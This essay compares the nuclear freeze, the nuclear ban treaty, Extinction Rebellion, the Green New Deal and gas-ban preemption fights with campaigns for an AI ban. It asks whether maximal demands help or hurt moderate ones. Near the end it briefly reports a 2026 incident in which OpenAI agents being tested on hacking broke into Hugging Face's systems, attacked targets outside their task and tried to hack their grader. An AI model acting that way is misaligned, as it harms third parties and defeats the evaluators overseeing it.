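Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, began the campaign in 1979. Peace groups were already asking for a moratorium on American nuclear weapons alone. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them most Americans would agree if the halt covered both sides. The goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral", she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. She published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. She planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then middle America, and only then enter elections. The organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups, to keep the campaign mainstream.

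The freeze was a milder demand than the one it replaced. It shows what a simple, sweeping and popular demand can do, but it is much weaker evidence about a demand that most people find extreme.

Supporters soon moved faster than the plan called for. In November 1980 they put the freeze to a vote in 62 western Massachusetts towns, and 59 approved it. On 12 June 1982 they filled Central Park in New York, and by the end of the day police estimated the crowd at a million, according to the Arms Control Association. Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn, and all but Arizona approved it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, counts 10.7 million votes in favour out of about 18 million.

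The freeze did better in polls than at the ballot box. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 in which an average of 72% supported it and 20% opposed it, or 78% support among people with an opinion. In the actual votes it won about 60%. The states that voted weren't a representative sample of the country, but most were in the north and west, where Wittner says the movement was strongest, so their results should have overstated national support. Some people who liked the idea when a pollster described it probably voted no after hearing the case against it.

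The support may also have been shallow. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) cites an April 1982 poll in which 74% favoured a freeze by both sides, while 56% had no opinion yet of Reagan's disarmament policies. That left the White House plenty of room to offer an alternative.

### What Congress did with it

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. Opponents in Congress usually offered a substitute that also sounded like disarmament, rather than just voting the resolution down.

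In June the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the freeze and endorsed Reagan's own proposal to cut warheads by a third, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reported. The House came closer to passing a freeze in August, but voted 204 to 202 for a substitute by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, that called for equal and much smaller forces without a halt in the meantime (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*).

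The resolution that Broomfield replaced had also called for approval of SALT II, a treaty Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev had signed in 1979 to limit long-range weapons, which the Senate had never ratified. His text dropped that call too. The practical loss was small because the House can't ratify treaties, but in this case a modest measure did fail along with the larger demand its sponsors had attached it to.

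| Date | Where | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | Senate committee | Endorse a freeze | Rejected in favour of Reagan's proposal |
| 5 August 1982 | House | Replace the freeze resolution with Broomfield's | Passed, 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House | Endorse a freeze | Passed, 278–149 |
| 20 July 1983 | House | Remove money for buying the MX missile | Failed, 207–220 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze proposal | Passed, 58–40 |

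The November 1982 elections removed 26 House members who had tended to support Reagan, and the new House passed the freeze resolution after 42 hours of debate. The resolution was non-binding, and Reagan's allies had weakened it by adding a clause under which a freeze would lapse unless the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on reductions within a set time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). MacKay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, judged it important only as a symbol.

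When the Senate set aside Kennedy's version that October, it signalled support for the "build-down" that Reagan favoured, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). Under a build-down, each superpower would retire more than one old warhead for every new one it deployed. Senators could support it as a reduction, which sounds better than a freeze, while the Pentagon went on replacing old missiles with more accurate ones. Reagan had already said in Oklahoma City in March 1982 that a freeze didn't go far enough. An opponent of an AI pause could likewise offer a plan that sounds more ambitious but wouldn't stop any AI development.

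Moderates achieved more through the budget. In December 1982 Congress refused to fund the start of production of the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads and the centrepiece of Reagan's arms build-up. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) called this the first defeat of a modern president on an important weapons appropriation, though they added that the votes only delayed the money. Many members also doubted the Pentagon's plan for where to put the missile, so the freeze campaign was not the only reason for the defeat.

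In May 1983, less than three weeks after endorsing the freeze, the House backed a presidential commission's compromise that combined a smaller MX missile force with arms control. In July, an attempt to remove the MX money failed. Only 207 members voted to remove it, while 278 had voted for the freeze, so at least 71 of the freeze's supporters didn't vote to cancel the missile. They gave up little by voting for the freeze, and doing so may have given some of them cover for a vote they thought more important.

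Even so, Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the administration secured only fifty of the missiles, and that senators wanted a serious commitment to arms talks in return for funding even those. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from 1983, told Wittner that getting the appropriations required "an arms control policy worthy of the name".

### How the White House fought it

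McFarlane also described a "huge effort" against the freeze. He gathered officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department and told each to make at least four public appearances in thirty days. Peterson found in the White House files that some advisers wanted to use the issue of abortion to divide Catholic bishops from the secular activists who ran the campaign. Others counted on evangelical Christians to oppose the freeze, though evangelicals, like other Americans, supported it by about three to one.

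Reagan himself questioned the campaigners' loyalty. In October 1982 he said that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters. On 11 November, nine days after most of the ballots, he told reporters that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, and he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles as evidence. Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control. An FBI report declassified in March 1983 supported Boland.

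Peterson thinks Reagan's charge planted doubt about the movement, partly because it had no single leader who could answer him. Any such doubt is not visible in the polls, where average support was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982, and the House passed its freeze resolution six months after Reagan's remarks. Campaigners for an AI ban face similar accusations, but they don't have the American Nurses Association and the Roman Catholic Church vouching for them.

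Those endorsements also seem to have helped the movement gain access to officials. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, proposed meeting freeze supporters because he didn't want the White House to become the antagonist of Billy Graham or forty Catholic bishops. Leicht would expect officials to avoid people they associate with a mass campaign, but Clark wanted to meet them because the campaign was so large. Peterson says the White House failed to carry out his plan before the midterms. Some years later the administration of George H.W. Bush asked Forsberg for advice on nuclear policy. Her training as a researcher probably made the invitation easier.

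### What moved Reagan

In 1992 Bush said, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," and credited "peace through strength" with bringing the Soviet Union to terms. Some historians, including John Lewis Gaddis, have also credited the American build-up. Mikhail Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American arms had intimidated them, though they would have been reluctant to admit it.

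Wittner gives most of the credit to the freeze movement and its European counterparts. He points out that from April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In Western Europe, protests against new American missiles frightened allied governments, which pressed Washington to negotiate. In January 1984 Reagan said publicly that he wanted to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev can't have prompted that speech, because he didn't take power until March 1985, but the approaching presidential election might have.

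The protesters' most surprising success began as a propaganda move. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option," offering to cancel the missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. On the night of the announcement Richard Burt, a State Department official, told a British disarmament campaigner that the idea came from the protesters' banners. Some officials later said the administration had designed the offer for Moscow to reject, and Margaret Thatcher admitted that she had gone along with it only because she hoped the Soviets would never accept it. Gorbachev agreed to it six years later, and the resulting treaty eliminated the missiles. A government that adopts an extreme demand for show may find it hard to back out if the other side accepts.

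That is one case, and it concerns the European protests more than the freeze. Wittner also relies heavily on interviews officials gave years later. The interviews show that the administration feared the freeze, but a government can fear a campaign and fight it hard without changing its policy. Peterson argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its force before the 1984 election and didn't influence policy in Reagan's second term, when the major agreements came. Reagan had also belonged to a group in 1945 that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, so some of his later enthusiasm was his own. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) suggests another reason for caution, arguing that after the backlash the administration redefined "strategic stability", roughly a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, to justify policies it already wanted.

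Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who had organised for the freeze as a student, reached a narrower conclusion from case studies and a statistical test. As Knopf (2018) explains in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Reagan meant to delay new talks until he had modernised the arsenal, and the freeze pushed him to start them earlier. Once talks began, protest had little influence on what the two sides discussed. Protesters could put arms control on the agenda and, at the end, help a treaty through the Senate.

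The dates fit Knopf's account best. The movement peaked in 1982 and 1983, when the Reagan administration opened strategic talks and softened its language. The treaties followed in 1987 and 1991, after the movement had shrunk and Gorbachev had taken power. If the build-up alone explained the change, Reagan would have had no reason to negotiate before finishing it.

The sociologist David Meyer, whose first book was about the freeze, calls the outcome "both less and more" than most activists had imagined. In *Froze and Reversed the Arms Race, June 12 anniversary*, Meyer (2022) warns against crediting any single event, since influence comes from years of accumulated effort. His book also says that changes in nuclear policy created an opening for the movement. Forsberg's proposal attracted little attention before Reagan won office, and his talk of fighting a nuclear war drew many recruits to the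 campaign.

The campaign may also have helped bring about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight, which Reagan announced in March 1983 and the campaign's members disliked. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* describes the plan as sincere but also partly an attempt to co-opt the freeze. The dispute over missile defence then held up the treaty on medium-range missiles until February 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to negotiate the two separately.

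### A ban without the countries that have the weapons

The freeze proposal would have left existing arsenals in place. A later coalition, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, sought to eliminate them and lobbied for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The UN adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, and it came into force on 22 January 2021. Its members promise not to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The coalition won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize.

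According to Knopf, the treaty's supporters knew that no nuclear-armed state would join. They expected the treaty to strengthen the moral norm against the weapons, as the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had done. To prepare for the treaty, they had held international meetings at which diplomats learned what a nuclear war would do to people. Knopf suspects that those meetings may have reduced the danger of war more than the treaty itself, at least in the short run.

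The nuclear-armed states still oppose the treaty. All nine boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The conference agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund for them. Melissa Parke, who heads the abolition campaign, credited the conference with influencing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law. Both came within two weeks of the closing session, but the French parliament had presumably been working on its law well before the conference began.

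Membership in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is growing slowly. The treaty had 73 members in February 2025, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*, and 75 at the end of 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) notes that this left the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

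Governments also disagree about whether the ban harms the older and more widely accepted Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT has 191 members. Those without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and five nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament. Opponents of the ban say that it sets up a rival standard, divides the NPT's members and does not address the reasons states rely on deterrence. Its supporters answer that it puts the NPT's disarmament promise into practice. Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reported that the ban's members affirmed at the December conference that the two treaties complement each other.

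Like the dispute over AI bans, this one is about whether a maximal demand weakens a modest agreement that already exists. The NPT's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, blame disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. None of this suggests that the ban treaty caused the NPT's problems, and the first of the three failures was in 2015, two years before that treaty existed.

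There is little sign that it helped either. Governments hardly mentioned the ban treaty in May, and the failed draft referred to it only a few times, according to IPS. The draft did mention the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing, which no earlier draft had done. Ban campaigners had worked for years to bring those effects to diplomats' attention, so they may have influenced the wording, if not the outcome.

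### How far the comparison with AI holds

The freeze had advantages that a ban on superintelligence lacks. Forsberg could state it in one sentence, and nobody had to define a dangerous weapon, because the limit was whatever each side already had. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets its limit at something nobody has built. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter was closer to a freeze, but it set the limit at a particular model, while the freeze would have held each side to what it had on the day the superpowers signed.

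The superpowers were also roughly equal, so neither would have given up a lead by agreeing to a freeze. Reagan disputed this and warned that a freeze would preserve a Soviet "margin of superiority", but it was hard to convince people who knew that both countries could already destroy each other. An AI company or country that believes it is ahead would see stopping as giving up its lead. Americans in 1982 had also seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city, whereas campaigners against superintelligence have to persuade people about a disaster that hasn't happened.

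A nuclear freeze was also easier to verify than an AI ban would be, though not simple. Satellites could watch missile sites and factories, but experts disagreed about whether anyone could check a halt in warhead production, as The Texas Observer (1982) reported. Forsberg addressed the problem by proposing a complete freeze. If a country may not produce, test or deploy any new weapons, an inspector who sees any of these activities has found a violation and needn't distinguish one missile from another. Yudkowsky and Soares use similar reasoning when they propose to monitor every large cluster of chips. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or serving a permitted one, so inspectors would need to get inside.

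The nuclear ban treaty shows the limits of an agreement that the countries with the weapons refuse to join. An agreement against superintelligence could likewise gather dozens of signatures without constraining the frontier AI companies if the United States and China stayed out. Its supporters could still hope to stigmatise the technology, but they might have very little time to do so if the companies are right about how soon it will arrive.

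Moderates in Congress had bargaining power in 1983 because the government was buying the missiles. A senator who wanted arms talks could withhold his vote on the MX missile until he got them. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so Congress has no annual vote on whether the next model gets built. But companies want laws from Congress, above all federal preemption of state AI rules, and an advocate of audits could ask a legislator to withhold preemption until the companies accept audits.

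## Climate campaigns and the backlash against gas bans

In AI debates, defenders of extreme demands often cite Extinction Rebellion (XR), a more recent campaign than the freeze. XR, a British movement known for blocking roads and bridges, demanded that the UK reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, emitting no more than it removed from the air. In June 2019 the government wrote a net-zero target for 2050 into law. The usual account is that XR's much earlier date made 2050 look moderate.

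### Extinction Rebellion and the 2050 target

The order of events rules out the simplest version of that story. In April 2018, ministers announced that they would ask the Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser, to review the long-term target (Evans 2018, *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions*). The target was then a cut of at least 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. XR held its first public action more than six months later, according to the date an early member gave in Prospect's *Climate activism after Just Stop Oil*.

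| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ministers say they will seek advice on the long-term target |
| 8 October 2018 | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, reports on 1.5°C of warming |
| 15 October 2018 | Ministers formally ask the committee for a net-zero date |
| 31 October 2018 | XR's first public action |
| April 2019 | XR's protests in London |
| 2 May 2019 | The committee recommends net zero by 2050 |
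| June 2019 | The 2050 target becomes law |

When ministers sent their request, The Independent's *Government urged to act fast on climate change* reported that they had asked their advisers how to virtually eliminate emissions within 30 years, so officials were already considering a date around 2050. They also wanted the answer by the end of March 2019, according to the Met Office Hadley Centre (2019), which gave evidence to the committee. If the committee had met that deadline, it would have published before the April protests. The advice was 277 pages long, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth* (2019), and the committee can hardly have rewritten it in the week or so after the protests ended.

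The protesters could still have affected how quickly ministers accepted the advice. Ministers had asked the committee whether this was the right time to set a net-zero target, which left them free to wait. The UK government's *Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy welcomes the Committee* praised the report but said the government was "not immediately accepting" its recommendations. On 5 June the Financial Times leaked a letter in which the Treasury warned the prime minister that the target might compete with other spending, according to New Power's *This is a winning transition*. The government still legislated eight weeks after receiving the advice.

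Public concern had risen by then. In early June about a quarter of Britons told the pollster YouGov that the environment was one of the three most important issues facing the country, the highest share it had recorded. XR had been in the news for much of April, and on 1 May the House of Commons had declared a climate emergency, one of the movement's demands. But Greta Thunberg's school strikes had spread across Britain that spring, and the BBC had broadcast a David Attenborough documentary about climate change during the protests, so the polls can't show how much of the rise XR caused. Theresa May had also just announced that she would resign as prime minister and had little time left to secure a legacy.

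XR may therefore have gotten the target adopted some months sooner. Knopf similarly concluded that nuclear freeze protesters affected when Reagan negotiated more than what he negotiated about. Nobody has tested whether hearing XR's demand for 2025 made MPs more comfortable with 2050, and the advisers had their own reasons for the later date. In *Urgent response needed from UK Government on net-zero emissions*, CCCEP, a research centre linked to the London School of Economics, also judged 2050 to be the earliest credible date for most sectors.

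There is little sign that the demand did harm, either. In *Revealed*, IPPR, a centre-left think tank that supports the target, puts later public support for it at around 60% and finds politicians more divided than voters. Extinction Rebellion (XR) suffered more than the target did. Rupert Read, who helped launch XR, told Prospect that by 2020 the movement clearly wasn't working and was becoming more purist, and he now wants a "moderate flank". In *It's 2025… now what?* (2025), XR still maintained that it had been right to ask for 2025.

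### The Green New Deal

American campaigners made a similarly ambitious demand at about the same time. In November 2018 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to Congress, joined young activists at a sit-in in Nancy Pelosi's office. In February 2019 she and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Green New Deal, a non-binding resolution calling for a ten-year programme to decarbonise the economy, with better-paid jobs, stronger bargaining rights and more money for higher education.

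*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) compares two surveys that researchers at Yale and George Mason universities ran four months apart. In the first, taken just before the Green New Deal became famous, 82% of registered voters had heard nothing about it, and 81% supported it after reading a short description. By the second, in April 2019, most had heard of it. Democrats still supported it overwhelmingly, but Republicans had turned against it, as the figures in Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* show.

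| Republicans who supported it | December 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 75% | 64% |
| Conservatives | 57% | 32% |
| Watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Watch Fox News less often | 71% | 56% |

In April, 4% of Republicans who had heard a lot about the Green New Deal supported it, compared with 85% of those who had heard nothing, according to Gizmodo's *Thanks to Fox News, Republicans Now Hate the Green New Deal*. Republicans who follow politics closely are probably more partisan already, so this gap overstates how much news coverage changed any one person's view. That difference in partisanship can't explain the fall in support among Republicans as a whole.

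The early support was partly due to the question's wording. The description voters judged in December listed attractive projects such as renewable electricity, a better grid and job training, but left out most of the social programme. The researchers also deliberately didn't name any sponsors, as The Hill's *Poll* reported, so the plan wasn't tied to a party. The freeze, too, did better in polls than at the ballot box after opponents had made their case.

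A later experiment, McConnell's *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* (2022), tested the effect of the policy's name on 1,203 people in the rural western United States. Some rated a policy that would cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure, and others rated the same policy with the name "Green New Deal" attached. The name lowered average support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. McConnell calls this 9.1 percentage points, but that is 0.64 divided by seven, not the share of people who changed sides. Republicans' ratings fell by 0.93 points and Democrats' by 0.29, though the Democrats' drop could be chance. When McConnell added a sentence about local wildfires, drought and heat, support recovered only slightly, which could also be chance. Fewer than 1% of the people she tried to reach answered, so the sample is a poor guide to the region, but this matters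 less when comparing randomly assigned groups.

The policy was equally ambitious in both versions, so its ambition can't explain the difference. In *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal*, Benegal and Green (2024) similarly found that people's views followed their party and hardly changed as the programme's stated cost rose. If voters react to AI bills in the same way, who sponsors a superintelligence ban may affect Republican support more than how strict its terms are.

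### Did it prepare the way for the Inflation Reduction Act?

Losing Republican voters matters less to a party that can pass laws alone. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without Republican votes and with none of their own to spare in the Senate. It was the largest climate law in American history, with an estimated $369 billion for energy and climate.

The sponsors of the Green New Deal claim credit for the act that eventually passed. Senator Markey's office's *Five Years in a Green New Deal World* (2024) describes a $10 trillion bill of April 2021 as a way to move the Overton window outwards. Senate Democrats then discussed $6 trillion, settled on a budget allowing up to $3.5 trillion, and finally passed an act worth $739 billion in all. The falling figures look like anchoring, but they would look the same if the final one had depended only on Joe Manchin, a West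 Virginia Democrat with coal interests who could block the bill. Nothing suggests that he began from $10 trillion.

Progressives also threatened to withhold support for a separate infrastructure bill until climate spending was secure, under the slogan "no climate, no deal". Congress passed the infrastructure bill in November 2021, nine months before the climate law, so the threat had lapsed well before Manchin agreed.

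Matthew Yglesias, a centrist commentator, argued in Slow Boring's *How the Green New Deal became the Inflation Reduction Act* that the law's content owed "relatively little" to the slogan. The Green New Deal combined public investment with tougher standards and social justice. In his view only the investment survived, and the movement's moderate critics had favoured that approach earlier. Activists lost their fights over nuclear power, carbon capture and new oil leases. But he also recalled a senior Democrat who had backed the young activists because he feared that the party would spend 2021 on health care and hoped that the slogan would put climate first. Yglesias had thought the theory absurd, but he conceded that it was almost exactly what happened.

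The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. In *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act*, Goodrich (2022), an officer of the Sunrise Movement, which organised the sit-in, agrees that the law isn't a Green New Deal. But he claims that the movement made clean-energy investment something Democrats had to pass. He points out that in 2009 Democrats had bigger majorities and couldn't bring a milder climate bill to a vote in the Senate. Leah Stokes, a political scientist who campaigned for the 2022 law, also credits outside pressure in a talk summarised by the Belfer Center, but she lists other causes, including the energy shock after Russia invaded Ukraine. The public's priorities had little to do with the law's passage. Yglesias cites a Gallup poll from the summer of 2022 in which about 2% of Americans named climate or the environment as the country's most important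 problem.

Scott Peters, a moderate Democratic congressman from California who opposed the Green New Deal, told Dumain (2024), in *Green New Deal backers take victory lap*, that "without the activism, nothing happens". But he also said that Republicans had claimed every Democrat supported the Green New Deal, which made cooperation harder. Leicht fears the same effect for AI safety. Peters's colleague Sean Casten, another moderate, doubted that anyone had ever lost a race over the environment.

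In July 2025 Republicans repealed or diluted much of the Inflation Reduction Act, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the spending the "Green New Scam", a play on the Green New Deal slogan. They would probably have attacked the law under any name, since no Republican had voted for it. But they kept many of the act's incentives for nuclear and geothermal power, according to CFR's *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025).

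### Gas bans

Campaigners against gas in buildings won laws before the backlash began. In 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to ban gas connections in new buildings. By May 2023 roughly 90 local governments had moved to phase out fossil fuels in many new buildings, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *New York to Ban Fossil Fuels in New Buildings* (2023), and New York was about to become the first state to do so by law.

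Other states moved faster in the opposite direction. Arizona, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Tennessee barred their cities from restricting gas in 2020, and 16 more states followed in 2021. None did in 2022, when the remaining bills met divided legislatures and Democratic governors' vetoes. Four bills passed in the first half of 2023, bringing the total to at least 24, according to S&P Global (2023). By August 2025 the total was 27, according to *Gas Bans Impact Housing Affordability as Electric Rates Soar* (2025) from NAHB, the home builders' association, which opposes the bans. In an earlier review of 46 votes in state chambers, S&P Global found that 71% of Democratic legislators and 1% of Republicans had voted against these laws.

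The courts added a separate obstacle. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, a federal law on appliance efficiency, preempted Berkeley's ban, and campaigners elsewhere became more cautious. Congress passed that law in 1975, so it wasn't a response to the bans, and a milder city rule about appliances could have failed for the same reason. S&P Global (2026) reported that the appeals court in New York upheld that city's and state's bans on 30 June 2026. The two courts now disagree, and NAHB's *New York, California Appellate Courts Uphold Appliance Gas Bans* (2026) calls the issue a strong candidate for the Supreme Court. NAHB, which represents home builders, is also working with members of Congress on an Energy Choice Act that would override state and local bans.

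### Did the states answer the bans or carry out a plan?

The people who lobbied for the state laws said they were responding to the bans. In Georgia, a gas industry representative said the state's bill was a response to bans that local governments around the country had announced, according to Sierra Club's *Gas Industry Fuels a Legislative Campaign to Keep Its Fires Burning*. The timing supports his explanation, since all of these laws came after Berkeley's ban.

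Most of the states that blocked local gas bans, however, were responding to bans passed elsewhere. Arizona legislators took away Tucson's power to restrict gas before the city had considered changing its building rules. A spokesman for the state's chamber of commerce said it wanted to "get ahead of what we viewed as an economically damaging trend", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *An 'Attack On American Cities' Is Freezing Climate Action In Its Tracks*. Berkeley, by contrast, kept its ban for about four years.

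Industries had also used state preemption against other local rules. *Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws* notes that states often preempt local rules at the request of the businesses those rules would affect. In 2018 California legislators barred new local taxes on sugary drinks until 2031, after the drinks industry had backed a ballot measure that would have made it much harder for cities to raise any tax. The industry offered to withdraw the measure in return for the ban on new drinks taxes, according to *Examining the Role and Strategies of Advocacy Coalitions*. Berkeley's existing soda tax survived. Even a measure as modest as a soda tax was enough to provoke preemption in a state that Democrats controlled.

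The bans seem to have determined when the gas industry acted, and perhaps how widely. They may also have hindered more moderate policies. Canary Media's *Cities want to ban natural gas in new construction* reports that some of the state laws against such bans were broad enough to limit local decisions about solar power, electric transport and permits for clean energy. A law aimed at bans like Berkeley's could therefore restrict cities that had only wanted to speed up solar permits. The Guarini Center's *Beyond Gas Bans* describes climate policies that cities could still adopt in the 20 states that had passed such laws by 2021. By the end of 2025, Maryland was developing an air-quality standard that would in effect end sales of gas appliances, according to S&P Global (2025).

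### When opponents can go over the campaigners' heads

The gas bans drew preemption because cities had passed them, a higher government could cancel them, and opponents backed by an organised industry controlled that government. XR and the Green New Deal's sponsors addressed national governments, which no higher legislature could overrule. Republicans who opposed the Green New Deal had to win elections before they could undo anything that came from it.

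By this reasoning, the Sanders and Casar bill can't be preempted because it is federal. The measures at risk are those that states have already passed, including the audit and reporting rules that moderate advocates want, and companies have their own reasons to seek a federal override. The soda tax case suggests that they would seek one even if nobody had called for a ban. The gas cases can't show whether calls for a ban make members of Congress more willing to agree, because the local laws in those cases were themselves the bans.

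The two national campaigns were most useful where people in power were already preparing something milder. British advisers had begun work on net zero before XR started blocking roads, and the Democrats had a majority and a president who had promised climate spending. In both cases the pressure seems to have made climate a higher priority, while others decided what the policies would contain. An advocate of AI audits would be in a similar position if a governing party already wanted an audit law but kept putting it off.

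Both campaigns also asked for more of something moderates wanted, an earlier date or a bigger budget, so a politician could grant part of the demand. A permanent AI ban and a two-year pause are related in this way because they differ mainly in length, but a ban and an audit are not. The climate cases therefore give more reason to expect that calls for a ban would help people who want a pause than people who want an audit.

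## What moved the AI debate between 2023 and December 2026

In March 2023 the leading AI companies ignored a letter asking them to pause for six months. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay proposing limits on what their companies build. Ban advocates think this change happened partly because they kept asking for more than seemed possible. Others attribute it to the AI systems, which by then were breaking into other organisations' computers. The dates rule out some of these claims, as they did with the climate laws.

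### How the window moves

Joseph Overton developed the idea of the Overton window in the mid-1990s. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to show donors how a think tank that doesn't campaign in elections or vote on bills can still affect policy. He ordered the possible policies on an issue by how much they have government do. The window is the range of those policies that politicians believe they can support and still win reelection.

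Joseph Lehman, a colleague of Overton's who helped name the Overton window, says in an article for the Mackinac Center that politicians rarely move it. They usually react to what voters already accept, so policy change follows political change, which follows social change. He says a politician who backs a policy outside the window is either one of the few leaders who can shift it alone or about to lose. On this account, asking a legislator for a ban achieves little by itself. The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* says that shifting the window always involves persuading the public, and that lawmakers then ratify the public's choice.

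The centre's 2025 article also accepts that events can play a part, but its main example shows how hard it is to separate their effect from that of campaigning. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and the campaign for stricter laws took decades. Drunk drivers had killed many people before then without changing the law. Overton designed the theory for an organisation whose work is persuasion, so the theory's emphasis on persuasion isn't surprising.

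### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2023 letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and that about 60% of respondents in one poll supported the six-month pause. Two months after the letter, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, but none of the three companies paused. That year, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because it might take a global surveillance regime and could still fail. In the autumn, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

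Over the next two years Washington moved the other way. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, his White House AI adviser said, "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws. In California, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but safety advocates won two state laws late in 2025. California's requires companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1m, and New York's requires faster disclosure and sets larger fines. Both would have been stronger without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, a political fund whose supporters include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Hindustan Times.

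The public hadn't turned against a pause by October 2025, when the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The Berkeley experts who discouraged Elmore in 2023 agreed that such polls showed people saw the danger, but said voters gave the issue little weight. If they were right, the public had supported the campaigners all along, but politicians had no reason to think the issue would affect votes.

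### The events of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | House of Lords debates extinction risk and a moratorium on superintelligence |
| March | British MPs propose an emergency power to shut down AI systems |
| June | Amodei asks for mandatory testing of advanced models; US export-control order cuts off access to two Anthropic models |
| July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face; AI company employees publish an open letter |
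| 3 September | Sanders announces his bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| Later in September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill; Alex Sobel introduces his in Britain |
| 3 November | US midterm elections |
| 30 November | Essays by Amodei and by Altman and Brockman |
| 2 December | Sanders calls AI a national emergency in the Senate |

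In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were being tested on their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of them took part. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. California's new reporting law didn't apply because the attack happened during an evaluation.

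The employees' letter appeared the same month, and Amodei's September essay links to it at the phrase "pacing the frontier". Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote in a post that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. He couldn't easily be accused of promoting Anthropic, because he left after four months there, two months before he would have owned any of his shares.

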